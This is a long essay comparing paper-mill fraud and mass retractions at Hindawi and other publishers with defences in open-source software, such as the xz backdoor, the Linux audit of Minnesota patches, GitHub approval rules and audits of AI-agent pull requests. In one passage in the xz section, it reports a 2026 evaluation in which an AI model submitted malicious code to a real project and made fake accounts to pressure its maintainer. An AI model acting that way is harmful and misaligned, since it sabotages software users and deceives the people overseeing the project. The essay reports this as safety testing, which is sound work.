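This works only if the guest editor can't overrule the objection. It also requires the journal's staff to find the reviewers, which is much of the work they hoped to delegate. Zhang criticised Wiley for emphasising screening software without committing to hire more editors for the Hindawi journals, since overworked staff can't properly supervise guest editors.

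The same rule limits the harm from reviewers whom authors suggest. An editor can use a suggestion to learn who works in the field, find the person's address on a university website instead of using the one supplied, and make sure another reviewer comes from elsewhere. Reviewers' affiliations matter too. BMJ Group retracted seven of the eight papers in a 2019 special issue after finding that the guest editor had chosen reviewers mostly from one university, according to Journal Metrics' *Guest edited special issues peer review risks*.

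Before a journal sends an acceptance letter, a program can also compare the reviews with earlier ones and check how quickly they arrived and how many other reviews the same people wrote that month. An editor who sees a problem then can ask for another review. After publication, the journal would have to investigate.

### The xz backdoor

Software's best-known failure of this kind happened at XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. It did not involve a flood of submissions. In autumn 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful patches. In 2022, when a volunteer named Lasse Collin was running the project largely alone, other accounts with little or no history complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and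 that the project was an unpaid hobby.

Jia Tan gradually took on more work and was publishing releases by March 2023. In February 2024 the account released a version with a hidden backdoor, which could have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Many investigators believe that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation, but nobody has publicly established who ran them.

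Most of the defences that projects use against slop would have let Jia Tan through. Jia Tan submitted useful patches, answered questions and built a good record over two years. Lamb's order of priority, which favours proven contributors, would have moved Jia Tan's requests up the queue.

Exhaustion made the offer of help attractive. Moreno describes a milder form of this problem at journals, where editors struggling to find referees may settle for whoever is available. A project with hundreds of unread pull requests is in a similar position when a stranger volunteers to review them. The offer deserves at least as much scrutiny as a patch, because a reviewer can approve many patches. If unfamiliar accounts complain about slow progress, that is a reason to delay a promotion.

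Attackers may no longer need people to pressure maintainers. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

GitHub's "triage" role lets volunteers label and close issues and pull requests but not merge code, so a project can accept help without giving away control. A new helper could start in that role, then review changes alongside a maintainer who compares the helper's judgements with their own.

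### Who may approve a change

Anyone can usually comment on a public pull request and mark it as approved. But if a project requires approvals before merging, GitHub counts only those from people with write access. A group of outside accounts therefore can't meet this requirement by approving one another's code, as a ring of reviewers can approve its own papers, but several approvals may still sway a tired maintainer. Projects can prevent this by allowing only people they have given access to submit formal approvals.

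Other settings limit insiders:

| GitHub setting | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one approval from someone other than the author | A maintainer merging their own change alone | Two accounts run by one attacker |
| Approval from named "code owners" for chosen files | Approval of sensitive code by someone unfamiliar with it | An owner who approves without reading |
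| New changes cancel earlier approvals | Adding bad code after a review | A hurried second approval |

Administrators can often bypass these rules unless the project applies the rules to them too. A project with one maintainer also has nobody to give a second approval, so the rules help least in projects like xz.

Under approval rules, reviewers would also have missed part of the xz attack, because Jia Tan put a crucial piece of the backdoor in the package that users downloaded and left it out of the public code. A project can prevent this by having a server build each release directly from the reviewed code, and by letting outsiders repeat the build and compare the results.

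### What verification costs

Publishers have been slow to tighten identity checks. STM's working group proposed a framework in March 2025, but Lloyd (2026) writes in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* that a year later most editorial systems still accepted a personal email address as proof of identity. Lloyd belongs to the group and runs a company that sells identity services, so he has a commercial interest in stricter checks, but his economic argument is sound. Paper mills depend on creating identities cheaply, and even a small extra cost per identity can make that unprofitable.

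Identity checks also burden honest researchers. Many use a personal address because they change employers often or have no university account. University login systems are common in Europe and the United States but not everywhere. STM suggests alternatives, such as the confirmed entries in ORCID records. Checking passports would cover more people, but STM expects such intrusive checks to deter many researchers. Some might move to journals with fewer checks.

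Moreno wants journals to invite more early-career reviewers, but their short records look most like those of invented reviewers. Journals could pair newcomers with established reviewers instead of excluding them, so that no paper depends on an unproven person's opinion alone. Software projects can do the same, since a second approval protects against both a newcomer's mistakes and an impostor's code.

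Revealing their identity is dangerous for some contributors. A programmer working on tools to evade censorship may fear their government, and someone who has escaped a stalker may not want their name to be searchable. Journals have also benefited from anonymous help. In its white paper, Wiley thanks several investigators who use pseudonyms, including Huanzi Zhang, who wrote the critique of Hindawi.

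An outside service could check a contributor's documents and tell the project only that a real person controls the account. If the service allowed one account per person, attackers would find it much harder to assemble a crowd of fake supporters. But the service would hold a list of names that hackers could steal or a court could demand, and a well-funded attacker could still recruit real people. A project that wants to keep anonymous contributors therefore needs to limit what any one account, including a named maintainer's, can do alone.

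## Investigating and removing what was wrongly accepted

Vetting editors and reviewers protects future papers, but a publisher that discovers a peer review ring also has to deal with the papers the ring has already approved. Hindawi had thousands of them, and in 2023 it retracted more papers than Retraction Watch had recorded for all publishers combined in any previous year. A software project has a similar problem when it learns that it merged a contributor's bad changes. It can undo them, but by then they may have reached users, and other code may rely on them.

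### The Hindawi clean-up

After the chief editor's complaint in April 2022, Hindawi's staff followed suspicious reviewers and editors from one journal to the next. In early August the company formed a team of its integrity, data and publishing staff and lawyers from Hindawi and its owner, Wiley. The team began assessing published articles on 6 September. By the end of the month it had listed 511 papers from 16 journals for retraction, based on reviewer activity alone, as a Hindawi executive explained in Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). Staff also held back unpublished manuscripts that any of the suspects had handled.

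Further findings, some from outside researchers, convinced Hindawi that it had to investigate thousands of papers. On 14 October 2022 it stopped publishing special-issue papers and then reassessed every special-issue manuscript still awaiting publication. From January to March 2023 it designed a faster procedure for papers already in print, and in April it announced about 1,200 more retractions. Hindawi had retracted an average of 26 papers a year from 2009 to 2019. In 2023 it retracted 3,936 by August, according to Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023), and over 8,000 by December. The total eventually passed 11,300.

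Captured special issues could keep publishing for six months between the first complaint and the pause. Hindawi could have paused the affected journals in the spring and reopened those that proved clean, since a publisher can end a pause far more easily than it can withdraw a retraction. But Wiley's interim chief executive put the revenue lost to the pause at $35 million to $40 million in one financial year, about an eighth of the $298 million that Wiley reportedly paid for Hindawi in 2021, according to Times Higher Education. That estimate doesn't include the cost of the investigation. Wiley also shut 19 journals over two years and told investors it would stop using the Hindawi name.

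### How Hindawi judged thousands of papers

A journal's editors normally investigate a suspect paper together with the publisher's integrity staff. In Wiley's white paper, Flintoft and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for a ring active in many journals, because only the publisher can compare records from all of them. Hindawi therefore investigated centrally. It looked for six indicators of manipulation:

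- a subject outside the scope of the journal or special issue
- contradictions in the description of the research
- a statement about data that didn't match the research
- inappropriate citations
- incoherent, meaningless or irrelevant content
- manipulated peer review.

The procedure had five steps:

1. Programs searched for fabricated text, review reports copied from other reviews, and reviews completed suspiciously fast. Staff also evaluated comments that outside investigators had posted on PubPeer.
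2. At least two people with PhDs, working for outside contractors, assessed each paper with the help of a questionnaire. A third person assessed it if the first two needed an arbiter. Hindawi's own staff trained the contractors and checked their work for consistency.
3. Software combined the findings into a score, and Hindawi retracted any paper whose score reached a threshold.
4. Hindawi asked the corresponding author to agree or disagree, then published a retraction notice in standard wording.
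5. The several hundred guest editors whom Hindawi banned received sanction letters, which also barred them from publishing in the company's journals.

Elisabeth Bik checked some of the retracted papers for Science Integrity Digest. Several from the *Journal of Nanomaterials*, including one about choosing a snow-melting agent, never used the term "nano". One paper described experiments on heart cells in its methods but reported results from patients. Another named its hospital as "XXX", which might mean that a ghostwriter forgot to fill in the customer's details. Bik noted that the authors might instead have hidden the name from reviewers and forgotten to restore it. She judged the retractions sound, but had looked at only a few of the thousands of retracted papers.

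Using several assessors helps most against careless mistakes. Suppose one assessor wrongly condemns 50 of every 1,000 sound papers. If two assessors work separately and a third settles any disagreement, they wrongly condemn about seven, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But if a corrupt guest editor handled an honest author's paper, every assessor would see the same fake reviews and might make the same mistake. Wiley hasn't disclosed the threshold, how much each indicator counted or how often the procedure made mistakes, so outsiders can't estimate how many sound papers it removed.

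### Innocent authors and vague notices

Hindawi listed all six indicators in its standard notice and stated that it had found "one or more" of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the research looked fake or only the peer review. Hindawi added that it had not investigated whether the authors knew about the manipulation. An honest author whose paper went to a corrupt guest editor got the same notice as someone who had bought a paper from a paper mill. Authors could also lose their publication fees, because Hindawi's fee policy, as quoted by a commenter on Retraction Watch, was that it "will not issue refunds of any kind".

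Flintoft and colleagues give two reasons why the notices contain so little detail. Details could help mills avoid detection, and Hindawi needed standard text to deal quickly with thousands of authors. The first reason justifies hiding how a program recognises a copied review, but not withholding the indicators that applied to each paper, since Hindawi had already published the list of indicators. Assessors had recorded their findings in software, which could probably have added the relevant indicators to each notice.

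That information would matter to a researcher who had relied on the paper. If only the peer review was false, the data may be real and another journal could review them properly. If the paper describes patients where it should describe cells, the researcher should discard it. Notices from other publishers have similar problems. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI says notices vary so much in detail, terminology and transparency that they are difficult to analyse systematically.

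Hindawi retracted such papers because it could no longer vouch for them. This is reasonable, because a journal tells readers that independent specialists have examined its papers. But many people take a retraction as a sign of misconduct, whatever the notice says. For a paper that may be sound, a new review by honest specialists would correct the record with less harm to the author.

### Did Hindawi act too late?

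Critics argue that outsiders had found the problem well before the publisher acted. In *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, the investigator James Heathers, who posts as jamesclaims, reports that readers had left more than 2,000 public PubPeer comments on Hindawi papers before August 2022. The examples he lists, dated February 2021 to May 2022, describe duplicated images, tortured phrases and meaningless mathematics. Heathers treats August 2022 as the month the company noticed. Hindawi says it began investigating that April, which is still more than a year after the earliest comment he lists.

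Both companies had a policy of not actively monitoring PubPeer, although they investigated concerns that people reported to them directly, so anyone who had already described a fault in public had to report it again. Even so, 2,000 comments don't prove 2,000 frauds, and outsiders couldn't see who had reviewed a paper. Hindawi's internal records exposed the rings, while outsiders spotted the nonsense in the papers sooner. Hindawi later used PubPeer comments as evidence and thanked Dorothy Bishop and Nick Wise for helping expand its investigation.

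Some signs could be found using only the dates that journals print on each article. Bishop found that papers in one 2022 special issue took an average of about 20 days to go from first submission to revised version. One paper might be reviewed and revised that quickly, but a whole issue is very unlikely to average so short a time. A publisher could calculate this average every week for all its journals.

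Heathers also argues that the clean-up was incomplete. Two years after the first mass retractions, a search for "bosom" turned up a breast cancer paper that Hindawi hadn't retracted, which listed two kinds of calcification, "microcalcification and microcalcification". Heathers found other nonsense papers by browsing special issues, and Wiley had moved them to its own website unchanged. These examples can't show how many bad papers remain, but Wiley could have run the same word search over its entire archive.

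### COPE's guidance on retracting papers in batches

COPE added a section on batch retractions to its guidance in September 2025. Each notice should state that the journal has found widespread, coordinated manipulation and that the article belongs to an affected group, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Before the notices appear, journals should offer a new review to authors who weren't involved. Hindawi's notices broadly include the recommended statements, but Hindawi had not tried to find out which authors were involved.

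New reviews would add to the shortage of reviewers. If researchers had requested them for one in ten of Hindawi's 8,000 retracted papers, and each paper needed two specialists, the publisher would have had to find 1,600 reviews. Paper mill customers could also make requests. A journal could reduce the number of requests by first requiring the original data and a short explanation of the work, though a mill might invent those.

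Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), editors make the final decision to retract unless they are compromised or have a conflict of interest. The publisher can investigate and advise, but COPE wants to limit the influence of the publisher's business interests. Leaving the decision to editors is hard when the batch is very large. By August 2023, *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*, a Hindawi journal, had retracted 585 papers that year, and an editor could hardly reconsider each one from the beginning. Editors could instead approve the criteria in advance, check a random sample of the decisions and personally decide disputed cases.

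COPE tells journals to retract as soon as the editor is convinced that a paper is unreliable, without waiting for uncooperative authors or their institutions. If an investigation will take several months, the journal should publish an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of serious questions about the paper. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose investigations have led to many retractions, called the advice on timing too vague, because journals can take many months to publish a notice after deciding to retract. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies widely. That is a good reason not to set a deadline for investigations, but Grey was criticising the delay after the decision, and COPE could still require journals to publish the retraction notice within a few weeks of deciding.

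Wiley planned to put expressions of concern on whole special issues where it suspected more bad papers but hadn't examined every paper. These notices warn readers quickly without declaring every paper unreliable. They also cast doubt on sound papers, so a publisher that uses them should set a date for resolving them.

### Mass retractions at other publishers

Publishers kept retracting papers in batches in 2025 and 2026. The table lists some of the largest batches reported in Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* and its related reports.

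| Publisher and journal | Papers | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, *Science of the Total Environment* | 165 | Suspicious authorship changes, editors' conflicts of interest |
| ASTM International, *Journal of Testing and Evaluation* | 166 | Compromised peer review in special issues and sections |
| Frontiers, five journals | 122 | Manipulated citations, undisclosed conflicts of interest |
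| Elsevier, *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* | 120 | Manipulated peer review in special issues |
| Sage, two journals bought from IOS Press | 77 | Concerns about peer review |
| Elsevier, *Ceramics International* | 56 | Overlapping images, doubtful data, suspicious authorship changes |

Many of the listed papers, but not all, came from special issues. At *Science of the Total Environment*, associate editors had handled at least 50 of the retracted papers despite having worked closely with the authors. Stricter vetting of guest editors would not have stopped those papers. The journal also lost its place in Web of Science, an index that many universities use to decide which publications count. It published over 10,000 articles in 2024, but in the year of the retractions it had published fewer than 1,000 by the time Retraction Watch reported on them.

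Sage bought its two journals in 2023, much as Wiley bought Hindawi's. Before buying journals, a publisher could have specialists read a random sample of recent papers and could check the journals' reviewer records. Even a thorough audit would have cost little compared with what Wiley paid for Hindawi.

### How many suspected papers journals retract

Journals have still retracted only a minority of the papers that specialists suspect. By March 2021, Bik and others had listed more than 1,300 likely paper-mill papers, and journals had retracted 370 of them, or about 28%, according to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*. Richardson and colleagues later found almost the same share, 28.7%, in a collection more than 20 times as large. The two lists probably overlap, and some of the suspicions may be wrong, but journals evidently did not catch up between the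 two counts.

Journals worldwide retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, according to *How to fight fake papers*, and most of the notices gave reasons that suggested fakery. The cancer study described earlier cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill papers published in the past 20 years. At 10,000 retractions a year, journals would need 40 years to retract them all, even if mills stopped today. 2023 was also an unusual year, because most of the retractions came from Hindawi alone.

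Retraction doesn't stop researchers from citing a paper. Cabanac's count of 764,000 articles that cite at least one retracted paper includes many written before the retraction, so it overstates the problem. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. A researcher who saved a copy years ago may never see the retraction notice, and others copy references from earlier articles without opening the original.

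Flintoft and colleagues recommend that publishers record each retraction in shared databases such as Crossref, which holds information on published articles. Reference managers and search engines could then warn anyone who tries to cite the paper. Journals can also check a manuscript's reference list before accepting it, as some screening tools already do. Neither step corrects the articles that cited the paper earlier. If a review of 20 clinical trials included two that journals later retracted, somebody has to recalculate its results without them.

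### Undoing a merged change

Most software projects use Git, a program that records every change. To undo one, a maintainer adds a change, called a revert, that does the opposite. This may take seconds if nobody has touched the same lines since. But suppose a contributor added a faulty function for reading dates, and six other parts of the program now use it. Reverting the change removes the function, and the program no longer builds. The maintainers must repair the function or rewrite the six parts that depend on it.

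A revert also doesn't reach copies that users have already installed. The project has to publish a corrected version and persuade people to upgrade. On PyPI, the main site for distributing Python packages, maintainers can "yank" a faulty release. Installation programs then skip it unless a user has asked for that exact version. Like a retracted paper, the release stays available with a mark against it, but installers act on the mark automatically, whereas a researcher has to notice it. Many companies specify exact versions to keep their software stable, though, and they may go on installing the faulty one.

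Researchers have used several measures of how often developers have to undo or repair merged changes.

| Study | What it counts | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reversals within 90 days in the pull request's most-changed file | 6.1% to 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reversals of individual commits | 0.17% to 1.38% | 0.90% to 1.6% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed fixes within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |

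Kraishan's figures are probably too high, because the method counts any reversal in the same file, even of somebody else's change. But it misses cases where developers rewrite bad code instead of reversing it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, studied individual commits, of which a pull request can contain many. They found that developers reversed Claude Code's commits less often than people's (1.1% against 1.6%), but reversed those of another agent, OpenHands, more often (1.38% against 1.03%).

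*Who Finishes the Job* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), the third study, checked most directly whether a later change repaired the original. It looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and altered at least one of the same files. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix within 30 days. The researchers then used an AI model to judge whether each possible fix really corrected the earlier change, and it confirmed fixes for only 4.5% of the pull requests. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 90% of the model's positive judgements. The table's lower figure of 3.7% covers the shorter period for which the researchers also had data on people's pull requests. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39.

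All these rates count only problems that somebody noticed and recorded, so the true rates of faulty code are probably higher. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so a project could wait a week before including a newcomer's merged change in a release. The wait would help less with faults that appear only when ordinary users run the software.

Of the fixes to agent-written changes, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the change. Somebody must still have been running that agent and paying attention to the project. A stranger who sends one pull request and disappears won't send fixes, so maintainers should expect to repair more of that person's mistakes themselves.

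### An audit of 435 Linux changes

In 2021 Linux developers had to audit all of the University of Minnesota's contributions after its researchers sent deliberately faulty patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to study whether reviewers would catch them. In April Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, banned the university and proposed reverting 190 of its earlier changes. Some others couldn't be reverted automatically because developers had already reversed or corrected them. In *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, Kroah-Hartman called this proof that the university's submissions were "almost universally wrong".

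Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the audit results for all 435 changes that the developers re-examined.

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Wrong and in need of a fix | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later change | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

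Reverting everything would have removed 349 correct changes and brought back any bugs they had fixed. Unlike retracting a sound paper, which harms its author and deprives readers of a finding, reverting a sound fix can break working software. The kernel developers avoided this by reviewing each proposed revert. Ts'o (2021), in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, wrote that quite a few of the original patches were getting a "this looks good, please don't revert". By the end of April the developers had dropped most of the 190 reverts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

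The search also missed the deliberately faulty patches, because the researchers had sent them from two false accounts, not from university addresses. Another kernel developer, Doug Ledford, therefore described the 190 patches as "collateral damage". Hindawi's investigators had a better starting point because they followed suspicious behaviour from one journal to another instead of relying on an institution's name.

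More than 80 developers helped with the review and the fixes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University*. If each of the 435 changes took 20 minutes, the work took 145 hours in total, or less than two hours per developer. Two volunteers with three hours a week each would need about 24 weeks for the same work.

### Auditing one account's merged changes

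A project needs a reason to start an audit, because even good contributors sometimes make mistakes. Suppose one account has 120 merged changes, all at least a month old. At the 4.5% rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for agents, maintainers would expect five or six of them to have needed a quick fix. Twelve or more would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such accounts, so that many would justify an audit. A single change that appears malicious would also justify one.

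The maintainers then need a complete list of the account's work, including changes it approved for other people, since Hindawi identified its first 511 papers from reviewer activity alone. The list should also cover accounts that seem linked, such as two that always approve each other's changes. Searching for an agent by its account is unreliable. Khosravani and Mockus found that this recovered only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits they could identify, because most carried a developer's name and mentioned the tool only in the commit message.

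Next they must decide whether to revert the changes immediately or leave them in place during the audit. Let q be the probability that a change is faulty, D the harm from leaving a faulty change in place and G the harm from removing a good one. Reverting first is better if

qD > (1 − q)G.

In the Linux audit, developers judged 388 changes to be either correct or still in need of a fix. Of these, 39 were faulty, so q was about 10%. Reverting first would then make sense only if a faulty change did more than nine times as much harm as removing a good one. That is likely for a suspected backdoor in a login program, but not for careless corrections to the documentation. A project can also apply the rule separately to different kinds of change, reverting those that affect security and leaving the others until someone has read them.

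At the hour and a half assumed earlier for a full review, reading all 120 changes would take 180 hours, or six weeks of work for the ten reviewers in the earlier example. Spending fifteen minutes on each would take 30 hours, and fully reviewing the riskiest 30 would take another 45, for a total of two and a half weeks. The riskiest would include changes to passwords, network access or the tests themselves. Changes that took many commits to finish also deserve priority. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, an agent's change with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

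Reading a random sample takes less work but leaves more uncertainty. If reviewers check 30 of the 120 changes and find nothing wrong, as many as nine of the other 90 could still be faulty. A project might accept that risk if the contributor was careless, but it shouldn't if the contributor may be an attacker, who needs only one change to survive. Then reviewers have to check everything, including the files in each release, since part of the xz backdoor was only in the release files and not in the public code.

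The maintainers can revert or correct each faulty change, then run the full tests. It is usually easier to revert the newest changes first, because later ones may depend on earlier ones. Git can list the releases that contain a given change, so the maintainers know which versions to replace. If a release was dangerous, they can also yank it.

The project should let the contributor explain before it publishes an accusation, unless the delay would endanger users. A person may have a good reason for a change that looks strange, and 80% of the Minnesota changes turned out to be correct. Maintainers can also explain each revert in its Git commit message. A sentence or two is enough to give later readers the specific reason, which Hindawi's notices left out.

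## Sharing warnings between journals and between projects

Hindawi banned several hundred guest editors, but it could ban them only from its own journals. Richard Bennett, a Hindawi vice president, warned in 2022 that "closing rings down at one publisher can simply move the problem to others", as Retraction Watch reported. Panelists at a library and publishing conference also pointed out that an author whose fake paper is rejected can submit it elsewhere, according to Research Information's *Charleston 2026* (2026).

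Software projects also pass the problem to one another. Lamb writes that some of the accounts that sent pull requests to DataFusion each sent them to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some opened over 500 requests. DataFusion's cap of three does little to limit someone who can turn to 19 other projects. In August 2026, three Apache Software Foundation data projects, Arrow, DataFusion and Iceberg, were all debating what to do about AI-generated pull requests and review comments, amdatalakehouse writes in *Apache Data Lakehouse Weekly*.

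An editor or maintainer who sees only their own queue may mistake one of 20 identical submissions for an ordinary one. Cafolla (2024), in *A community-driven boost for research integrity*, writes that paper mills targeted several publishers at once because they knew publishers didn't share information about submissions.

### How the STM Integrity Hub works

STM, the publishers' trade association, launched the Integrity Hub in 2022 to close that gap. A publisher's staff can upload a manuscript that worries them, or its submission system can send every new manuscript automatically. The Hub then runs the screening tools the publisher has chosen and returns any warning signs, but it doesn't reject manuscripts itself.

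By September 2025 the Hub offered 15 tools. The Papermill Alarm, from Adam Day's company Clear Skies, looks for papers that resemble known mill products. Other tools search the reference list for retracted papers and look up PubPeer comments. Elsevier and Springer Nature contributed programs they had built for their own use. Integrity staff at different publishers also add fake email addresses and domains to a shared watch list, according to Joris van Rossum, the Hub's director. If one publisher discovers a mill's domain, the others can look for it the same day.

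One of the Hub's tools finds manuscripts that an author has sent to several journals at once. It compares each new manuscript with those under review at other participating journals, whichever publisher owns them. Once a journal accepts or rejects a manuscript, the Hub removes it from the comparison, so an author can submit a rejected manuscript elsewhere without causing an alert.

When the pilot began in October 2023, the tool compared only details such as titles and abstracts, which a paper mill could easily reword. Elsevier then gave the Hub a program that compares full texts. By May 2024, 12 publishers were checking 35,000 manuscripts a month, and about 1% were also under review at another participating journal. In an STM survey, respondents thought about half of such duplicates came from mills.

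The tool can find a duplicate only if both journals take part. If participating journals receive a quarter of all submissions and a mill sends one manuscript to two journals at random, both will be participants about 6% of the time. If participants received half of all submissions, that would rise to 25%. Each new publisher therefore makes the tool more useful to the others. The Hub now screens about 2.4 million manuscripts a year. Publishers released 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025, according to STM, and rejected many others, so the Hub probably screens less than a third of submissions.

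A mill can also avoid the duplicate check by waiting for one journal's rejection before trying the next. That takes longer, which matters to customers with a promotion deadline, but the check does little to stop rejected fakes from being submitted elsewhere. The watch list can catch some of them if the mill reuses its email addresses. STM says tools for recognising patterns across publishers are still in development.

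### How many fakes the Hub stops

STM (2025) and STM (2026) give these figures for the Hub, from which the last row follows.

| | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers using it | over 35 | over 50 |
| Papers screened each month | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Screening tools | 15 | 20 |
| Suspected mill papers intercepted each month | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share intercepted | 0.8% | 0.5% |

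The figure of 1,000 comes from the participating publishers' own estimates, as AIP Publishing (2025) stated when it joined. The number of papers screened grew by 60% in nine months while the number intercepted stayed the same. STM may not have updated the estimate, since the data in its 2026 figures are still dated September 2025.

Even 0.8% is well below other estimates of how many submissions are fake. COPE and STM found between 2% and 46% at different journals, and Wiley's tool flagged 10% to 13% in its pilot. If 2% of the papers that the Hub screened in 2025 were fake, publishers would have received 2,500 fakes a month and intercepted 40% of them.

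The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A flagged paper may be genuine, but publishers presumably count a paper as intercepted only after somebody has acted on the warning. Editors also reject many fakes for being dull or out of scope, and nobody records those as mill papers. Elsevier, Frontiers, Springer Nature and Wiley use their own detection tools alongside the Hub, so they may not credit the Hub with everything they catch. The COPE and STM study may also have overrepresented journals with known problems, and some fakes get past every tool. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each explanation contributes.

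The duplicate check may account for much of the total. At the 2024 rates, 125,000 manuscripts would include 1,250 duplicates, about 625 of them from mills. The Hub can save reviewers a lot of work even if it misses most fakes. If half of the 1,000 papers would otherwise have gone to two reviewers each, intercepting them saves reviewers from writing 1,000 reports a month.

Small publishers probably gain most, because they can't build such tools or employ large integrity teams. But according to STM's *Integrity Hub*, joining requires a legal agreement and a fee based on the number of submissions, and STM vets applicants that aren't its members. A journal run by a few academics without a budget may therefore struggle to join.

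### Volunteer investigators and United2Act

Some of the most useful warnings come from people outside publishing. Volunteer investigators, often called sleuths, search published papers for fraud and post what they find on PubPeer, blogs or social media. In September 2022 Nick Wise posted that ten papers in a Hindawi special issue on wireless energy had been submitted on the same day, with nearly identical email addresses from a university that none of the authors attended. Any publisher could read the post and search its own records for the same pattern.

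According to STM, some publishers set up alerts for PubPeer comments on their journals, or use a browser extension that marks papers with comments. Some have a dedicated address for investigators' reports, while others deal with each report as it arrives. One publisher's representative described adding an investigator's findings to the company's own inquiry. The Hub also uses PubPeer as a source, so a comment on an old paper can draw attention to a new manuscript.

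Anyone can read a public comment, including small journals outside the Hub and researchers about to cite the paper. But the comment also alerts the paper mill and may harm an author who later turns out to be innocent. Investigators complain that publishers act slowly and explain little, and Hindawi's slow response to comments on its papers gives some support to this complaint. Publishers could address part of it with little effort by telling investigators when an inquiry starts and ends.

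These investigators are also volunteers with limited time. Publishers that rely on them to find fakes after publication are passing the work from one group of unpaid people to another. Publishers that earn fees from the papers could pay for some of this work.

United2Act, which STM and COPE support, tries to coordinate publishers with universities, funders and investigators. It grew out of an online summit in May 2023 with 40 participants from 15 countries, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *United2Act Against Paper Mills* (2024). It now has 58 signatory organisations. Five working groups covered education, faster correction of published papers, research on mills, checking that researchers are genuine, and communication between the different groups. Their first phase, which ended in June 2025, produced guidance, training material and a common vocabulary. The second phase aims to get people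 to use all three and to reach more funders.

This work doesn't identify particular mills or authors, so it can't stop a fake paper from moving between journals. But universities and funders, unlike publishers, can stop rewarding people for buying papers.

### Why publishers can't share everything

A journal receives manuscripts in confidence. An author may have an unpublished discovery or a patent application to protect, and reviewers usually expect the journal to keep their names private. Names and email addresses are personal data, so in Europe a publisher needs a legal basis to share them, and people there generally have a right to see and correct what an organisation holds about them.

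Competition law creates another difficulty because publishers are rivals. If they agreed to refuse an author's papers, they might be organising an illegal boycott. The Hub's members therefore share warning signs, but each decides independently what to do about a manuscript. A publisher that tells others that a named researcher bought a paper could also face a defamation claim if the accusation is false. Many legal systems protect warnings shared in good faith with people who need them, but a cautious lawyer may still advise against sharing them.

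A mistake on a shared list does much more harm than a mistake at one journal. If 5% of the entries on a list of 1,000 people are wrong, fifty innocent researchers could lose access to every publisher that uses the list, probably without knowing why. Copying can also make an error look independently confirmed. If one publisher adds a name and four others copy it, a sixth may mistake one warning for five separate ones.

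Honest authors can trigger a warning through a misunderstanding. One reader of van Rossum's article described how an author who receives harsh reviews and an invitation to revise might submit to another journal instead. If the first editor still expects a revision, the manuscript stays in the Hub's comparison and looks like a duplicate. The reader suggested that editors ask authors straight away whether they intend to revise, and wanted anyone placed on a list of offenders to be told and given a chance to reply.

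Participants in the conference panel similarly wanted publishers to keep suspicions, confirmed findings, public retractions and general trends separate, because each justifies a different response. A suspicion might justify a closer look at a manuscript, but not a refusal to consider it. Each entry in a shared record could also list who made it and on what evidence, and expire after a year or two unless somebody confirms it.

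Lists of email domains are less risky than lists of people. But some mills obtain accounts at real universities, and blocking a whole university's domain would shut out its honest researchers.

### What software projects can already see

Most open-source submissions are public from the start, so confidentiality is much less of an obstacle. A maintainer who receives a doubtful pull request can check the sender's GitHub profile for other requests to public projects and see how many maintainers merged. Journal editors have no similar record of an author's other manuscripts. But if each lookup takes three minutes, checking the senders of 45 submissions a week would take more than two hours of the ten reviewers' 30.

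Some defences against slop help the project that uses them but may hide evidence that would have warned other projects. When a project turns off pull requests, nobody can see its existing ones either, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). In June 2026 GitHub was also preparing a way to archive poor requests, which would hide them from the main list.

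Projects do share rules. The AI policy of Asterisk, a program for running telephone systems, refers contributors to DataFusion's explanation of why code is unhelpful when its sender doesn't understand it. Shared rules, like United2Act's guidance, help people who read them.

### Shared lists of contributors

Vouch, the approval system that Ghostty's creator released, lets projects reuse one another's lists of approved and blocked contributors. A shared list of approved people is easier to exploit than a shared blocklist, but it is kinder, because a newcomer left off it by mistake is no worse off than before.

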